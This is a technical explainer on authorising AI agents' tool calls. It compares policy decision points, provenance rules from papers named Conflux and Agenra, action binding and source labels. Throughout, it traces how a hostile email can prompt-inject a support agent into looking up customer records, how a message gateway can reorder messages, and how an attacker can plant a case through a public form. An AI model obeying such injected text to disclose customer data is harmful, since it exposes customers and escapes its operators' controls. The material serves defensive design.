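The narrow-only rule can't supply the missing fact, so a PDP with no connection to the case database must let support workers read either every customer's record or none. Allowing access to every record may be acceptable for data that isn't sensitive, and it at least makes clear how much access workers have.

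The PDP may receive the agent's case number, but the policy must not treat it as a reason to allow the call. A company can test its policies for this by taking stored requests, deleting everything the caller merely asserted, and evaluating them again. Any "allow" that becomes a "deny" reveals a violation, though only for the requests in the test. The test belongs with the policy because, under AuthZEN's general standard, the PDP is supposed to trust the values the PEP sends.

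A proxy could also enforce the rule automatically. Baran distinguishes a gateway, which can only pass or stop a request, from a hook inside a proxy, which can rewrite it. In Baran's example, the hook removes the tools that the user is not allowed to call, so the model never sees them. A similar hook could delete the case number supplied by the agent before it reaches the PDP, and replace it with a value from the database if one is available. None of this works if the agent can reach the tool server by another route.

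Gazitt applies the same principle in the opposite direction, to what a PDP may send to a login service. If the PDP returns a token lifetime of 300 seconds, the login service must shorten a longer-lived token but may not lengthen a shorter one. If the login service ignores an extra group membership because it doesn't recognize the field, the token is only less useful. But if it ignores a restriction, the token grants more access than the PDP approved, so Gazitt requires the login service to treat the "allow" as a denial.

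### Everyone who influenced the call must have permission

Looking up the case doesn't stop a hostile email that cites a real one. *Conflux* instead checks whose information influenced a call and whether each of those people could have performed the action themselves. It doesn't check whether the claims in the call are true.

Let DC be the set of everyone whose information reached the action or its important arguments, and let P(u, a) mean that u currently has permission for action a. The rule is:

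```
permit a only if
    DC is known and not empty, and
    P(u, a) holds for every u in DC
```

The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, and the language model has no part in the decision. When the agent reads something by a new author, the set of permitted actions can only shrink, because that author must also have permission.

In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status from a report Ben wrote. Ava chose the task and Ben's report supplied the status, so both influenced the update. The system permits it only if both are allowed to update the record. A stricter system might refuse any argument taken from a document, which would block this useful task even when Ben is allowed to make the change.

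For `get_customer`, the rule denies both calls that began with a hostile email, because the stranger who wrote the email has no permission to read customer records. It makes no difference whether the case number was real. But the rule allows the call with the closed case, because only Alice's notes influenced it and Alice may use the tool. The rule checks whether someone may take that kind of action, not whether the justification is valid. Combining it with a lookup would stop all three calls.

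This protection would also block legitimate support work. An ordinary customer who writes in about a late parcel has no permission to call the company's internal tools either, so once Alice's agent has read the email, the rule blocks the lookup it needs to help the customer. *Conflux* suggests having the agent take sensitive actions before it reads untrusted material, or read that material in an isolated branch. Alice's agent could fetch the records for her assigned cases before opening the mail. But reordering the work doesn't help if the agent has to read the email to learn which customer needs help. The company would need some way for Alice to lend the customer a narrow permission. The current design defines such delegation but does not yet enable it.

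The paper proves that the rule prevents an action from going ahead when someone who influenced it lacked permission. The proof has five assumptions:

1. **Mediation.** Every relevant action goes through the check.
2. **Accurate provenance.** The records identify everyone who influenced the action, including anyone who affected the choice of tool or controlled which messages reached the model.
3. **Conformance.** The software applies the rule as written.
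4. **Binding and recheck.** The action that runs is the one the software checked, and the permissions are still current.
5. **Known context.** The set of influencing people is known and not empty.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the record no longer shows the attacker's involvement. The assumption therefore requires every new document to list its sources' authors too. Ordinary copying and pasting between programs would often lose that information.

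Correct authorship isn't always enough either. *Conflux* describes an attacker who controls a message gateway. The attacker delivers a harmless message from a trusted person but holds back or reorders a conflicting message from someone else. This changes what the model does, even though the attacker wrote nothing and each delivered message has the right author. At Alice's company, the attacker might deliver a manager's request to send a customer their details and hold back the follow-up warning that the request was a scam. The proof doesn't cover this case unless the records also name whoever controls the gateway.

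The proof also covers only actions with outside effects. Separate checks handle disclosure through reading and the sending of messages, so a company that applied the rule to `get_customer` would go beyond what the paper proves. The evidence so far is the proof and tests on small formal models. The paper's runs on AgentDojo only read data, so it isn't known how often the rule would block legitimate work.

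### Following one argument back to its origin

*Agenra* tracks where individual arguments came from, which is a narrower question than who influenced the call. In its main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. A tool named `Sanitize` selects the public fields. The policy requires the body of the message to come from that tool:

```
origin report_body {via: Send  argument: body  producer: Sanitize}
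```

The agent passes a reference to a stored result instead of pasting text into the call, and the monitor looks up which earlier call produced that result. A result from another tool doesn't qualify, even if its text is identical.

A similar rule could require the `case` argument of `get_customer` to come from the company's case-search tool. The invented number would fail because it came from an email, and the closed case's number would fail because it came from Alice's notes. The real case's number would also fail if the agent copied it from the email, but the agent could run the case search, get the same number and pass the check. *Conflux* would still deny that call, since the stranger's email prompted it.

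These rules are easy to make too weak. The rule above constrains only the last step, so an agent could run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send the result. *Agenra* closes this gap with a second rule that requires the input to `Sanitize` to come from the tool that reads the report. The stricter policy still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. In the customer-service version, the case search could return an open case that belongs to someone else.

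A different part of the language could handle that by letting a policy name a slot that only a designated lookup may fill. In the report example, the slot holds Alice's address from the company directory, and the monitor compares it with the actual recipient. If a later lookup returns a conflicting value, the monitor discards the stored one. The case system could fill a slot with the customer named on Alice's open case, and the policy could then permit `get_customer` for that customer only.

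The work is mostly in writing and maintaining the rules. Somebody has to declare what every tool reads and produces, and changes can have surprising effects. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the monitor searches the permissions in order, starting with the one for B. If an engineer widens that first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up. The task can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. *Agenra* includes checks for such changes. On 51 revisions written for the evaluation, the checks approved all 21 that kept the existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that didn't. They don't establish that a revision is safe. Raising the limit from one message to two, for example, keeps every old workflow intact but also permits a second message.

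### The verdict covers one exact action

Action binding, which the receipts in the worked example already have in part, restricts how the agent can use a verdict after the PDP has decided. The hash stops the agent from using the verdict for another customer's record, the nonce from using it twice, the named audience from using it at another server, and the expiry time from using it after it expires. None of this affects case-99999, because the agent uses the verdict once, immediately, at the right server and for exactly the call that the PDP evaluated.

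A nonce works only if the server remembers the ones it has seen, which Tulshibagwale and colleagues note may not be feasible when several copies of a server share no memory. Their tokens don't resist replay by themselves, so their design relies mainly on short token lifetimes. A call can still be replayed within the same minute, which would move money twice if the call is a payment, although a replayed `get_customer` call reveals nothing new to someone who already has the record.

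The hash can also leave out part of the action. *Conflux* lists default values among the things its software doesn't yet bind. Suppose `get_customer` had an optional setting for how much of the record to return, and the tool's developer changed the default from "basic" to "full". The agent's arguments and their hash would stay the same, but the server would return more data. Baran also warns that a gateway may buffer only part of a request's body and base its decision on that part.

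For actions that a person must approve, *Agenra* goes further than a hash by tying each approval to one exact call and to specific stored values. If the agent edits the summary, or recomputes it and gets identical text, the old approval no longer works. People may have to approve the same content twice, but an agent can't substitute a value from another source just because it looks the same.

### The verdict labels each fact's source

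A tool server can't refuse a verdict because of a caller-supplied premise if it doesn't know that there was one. The PDP could sign a list like this with its decision:

```
fact        value                source           purpose
subject     alice@example.com    login service    who is asking
resource    cust-12345           caller           what the tool will fetch
case        case-99999           caller           reason for access
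```

The tool server could then refuse any verdict in which the reason for access came only from the caller. It would need the purpose column to tell that reason apart from the customer number, which also came from the caller, because a rule that rejected every caller-supplied value would reject every call. If the values are private, the verdict could contain hashes of them instead.

A derived value should get the label of its least trusted input. If the gateway computes `case_format_ok: true` from a number the agent supplied and labels the result "gateway", the label doesn't show that the result depends on the agent's input. *Agenra* follows this rule, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. In *Conflux*, a single input with no known author makes the whole context unknown, and the system denies the action.

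A tool server that doesn't support the labels gets no protection from them. Farley's receipt format has this problem, since a verifier may ignore the evidence list. Gazitt's token draft has a stronger mechanism. The PDP can mark certain fields as critical, and a login service that doesn't understand a critical field must treat the "allow" as a denial. A verdict format could mark source labels as critical in the same way, but older servers would refuse every verdict that carried them until someone upgraded the servers.

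Instead of refusing outright, the tool server could look up the labelled fact itself if it can reach the case database and the PDP can't. The OpenID Foundation lists a draft profile for "obligations", which are actions the PEP must perform to honour a decision. With a suitable obligation type, the PDP could return "allow, after confirming that the case is open". The decision would then no longer present an unchecked fact as true, and it would specify which fact the server must check.

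The company also has to keep the labels for later audits. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid logging complete transaction tokens, because anyone who read the log could replay them. The company may instead log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. An auditor who has only the unsigned contents must trust that the log is accurate, so a company that wants signed evidence about sources should keep that evidence in a separate record that can't be used to gain access.

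The labels are only as reliable as whoever writes them. If a configuration error makes a PDP label every field "case database", it will produce well-formed verdicts that mislead every server. Even when a label is accurate, the fact it describes may be wrong.

### Trusted sources can hold planted data

An attacker can still get a call allowed when the PDP queries the case database, the verdict covers the exact call, and every label is accurate. Suppose the attacker fills in the complaint form on the company's website in the name of cust-12345 and reports a late parcel. The case system opens a case for that customer and assigns it to Alice. The attacker then sends an email requesting the customer's address. The database correctly shows an open case for this customer, assigned to Alice, so the PDP allows the call.

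The database is an authority on whether a case is open, but its record of who opened this one is a stranger's claim. *Agenra* acknowledges two versions of this problem. A compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its rule, and a trusted tool can retrieve text that an attacker wrote. The trust label in *Agenra* therefore records only that someone declared the origin trusted, not that the content is correct. The rule in *Conflux* would deny the lookup if the system recorded the attacker as an author of the case or the email. It would also deny the lookup if the records named the customer, who may not use the tool either, so it would block lookups for every genuine complaint.

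The company could require customers to log in before they open a case. The case would then be only as reliable as the login, and the login only as reliable as the password reset process, which is what failed at Instagram. Each check relies on another source, so at some point the company has to trust a source without checking it further.

To decide where to stop checking, the company can list everyone who can write to the source of each fact that can turn a "deny" into an "allow", including through public forms, imported files and other agents. A staff directory that only two administrators can edit is a much better place to stop than a case system that creates records from anonymous messages. If outsiders can write to the case system, it could mark a complaint as unconfirmed until the customer responds through contact details already on file. The PDP's rule could then require a confirmed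 case instead of just an open one.
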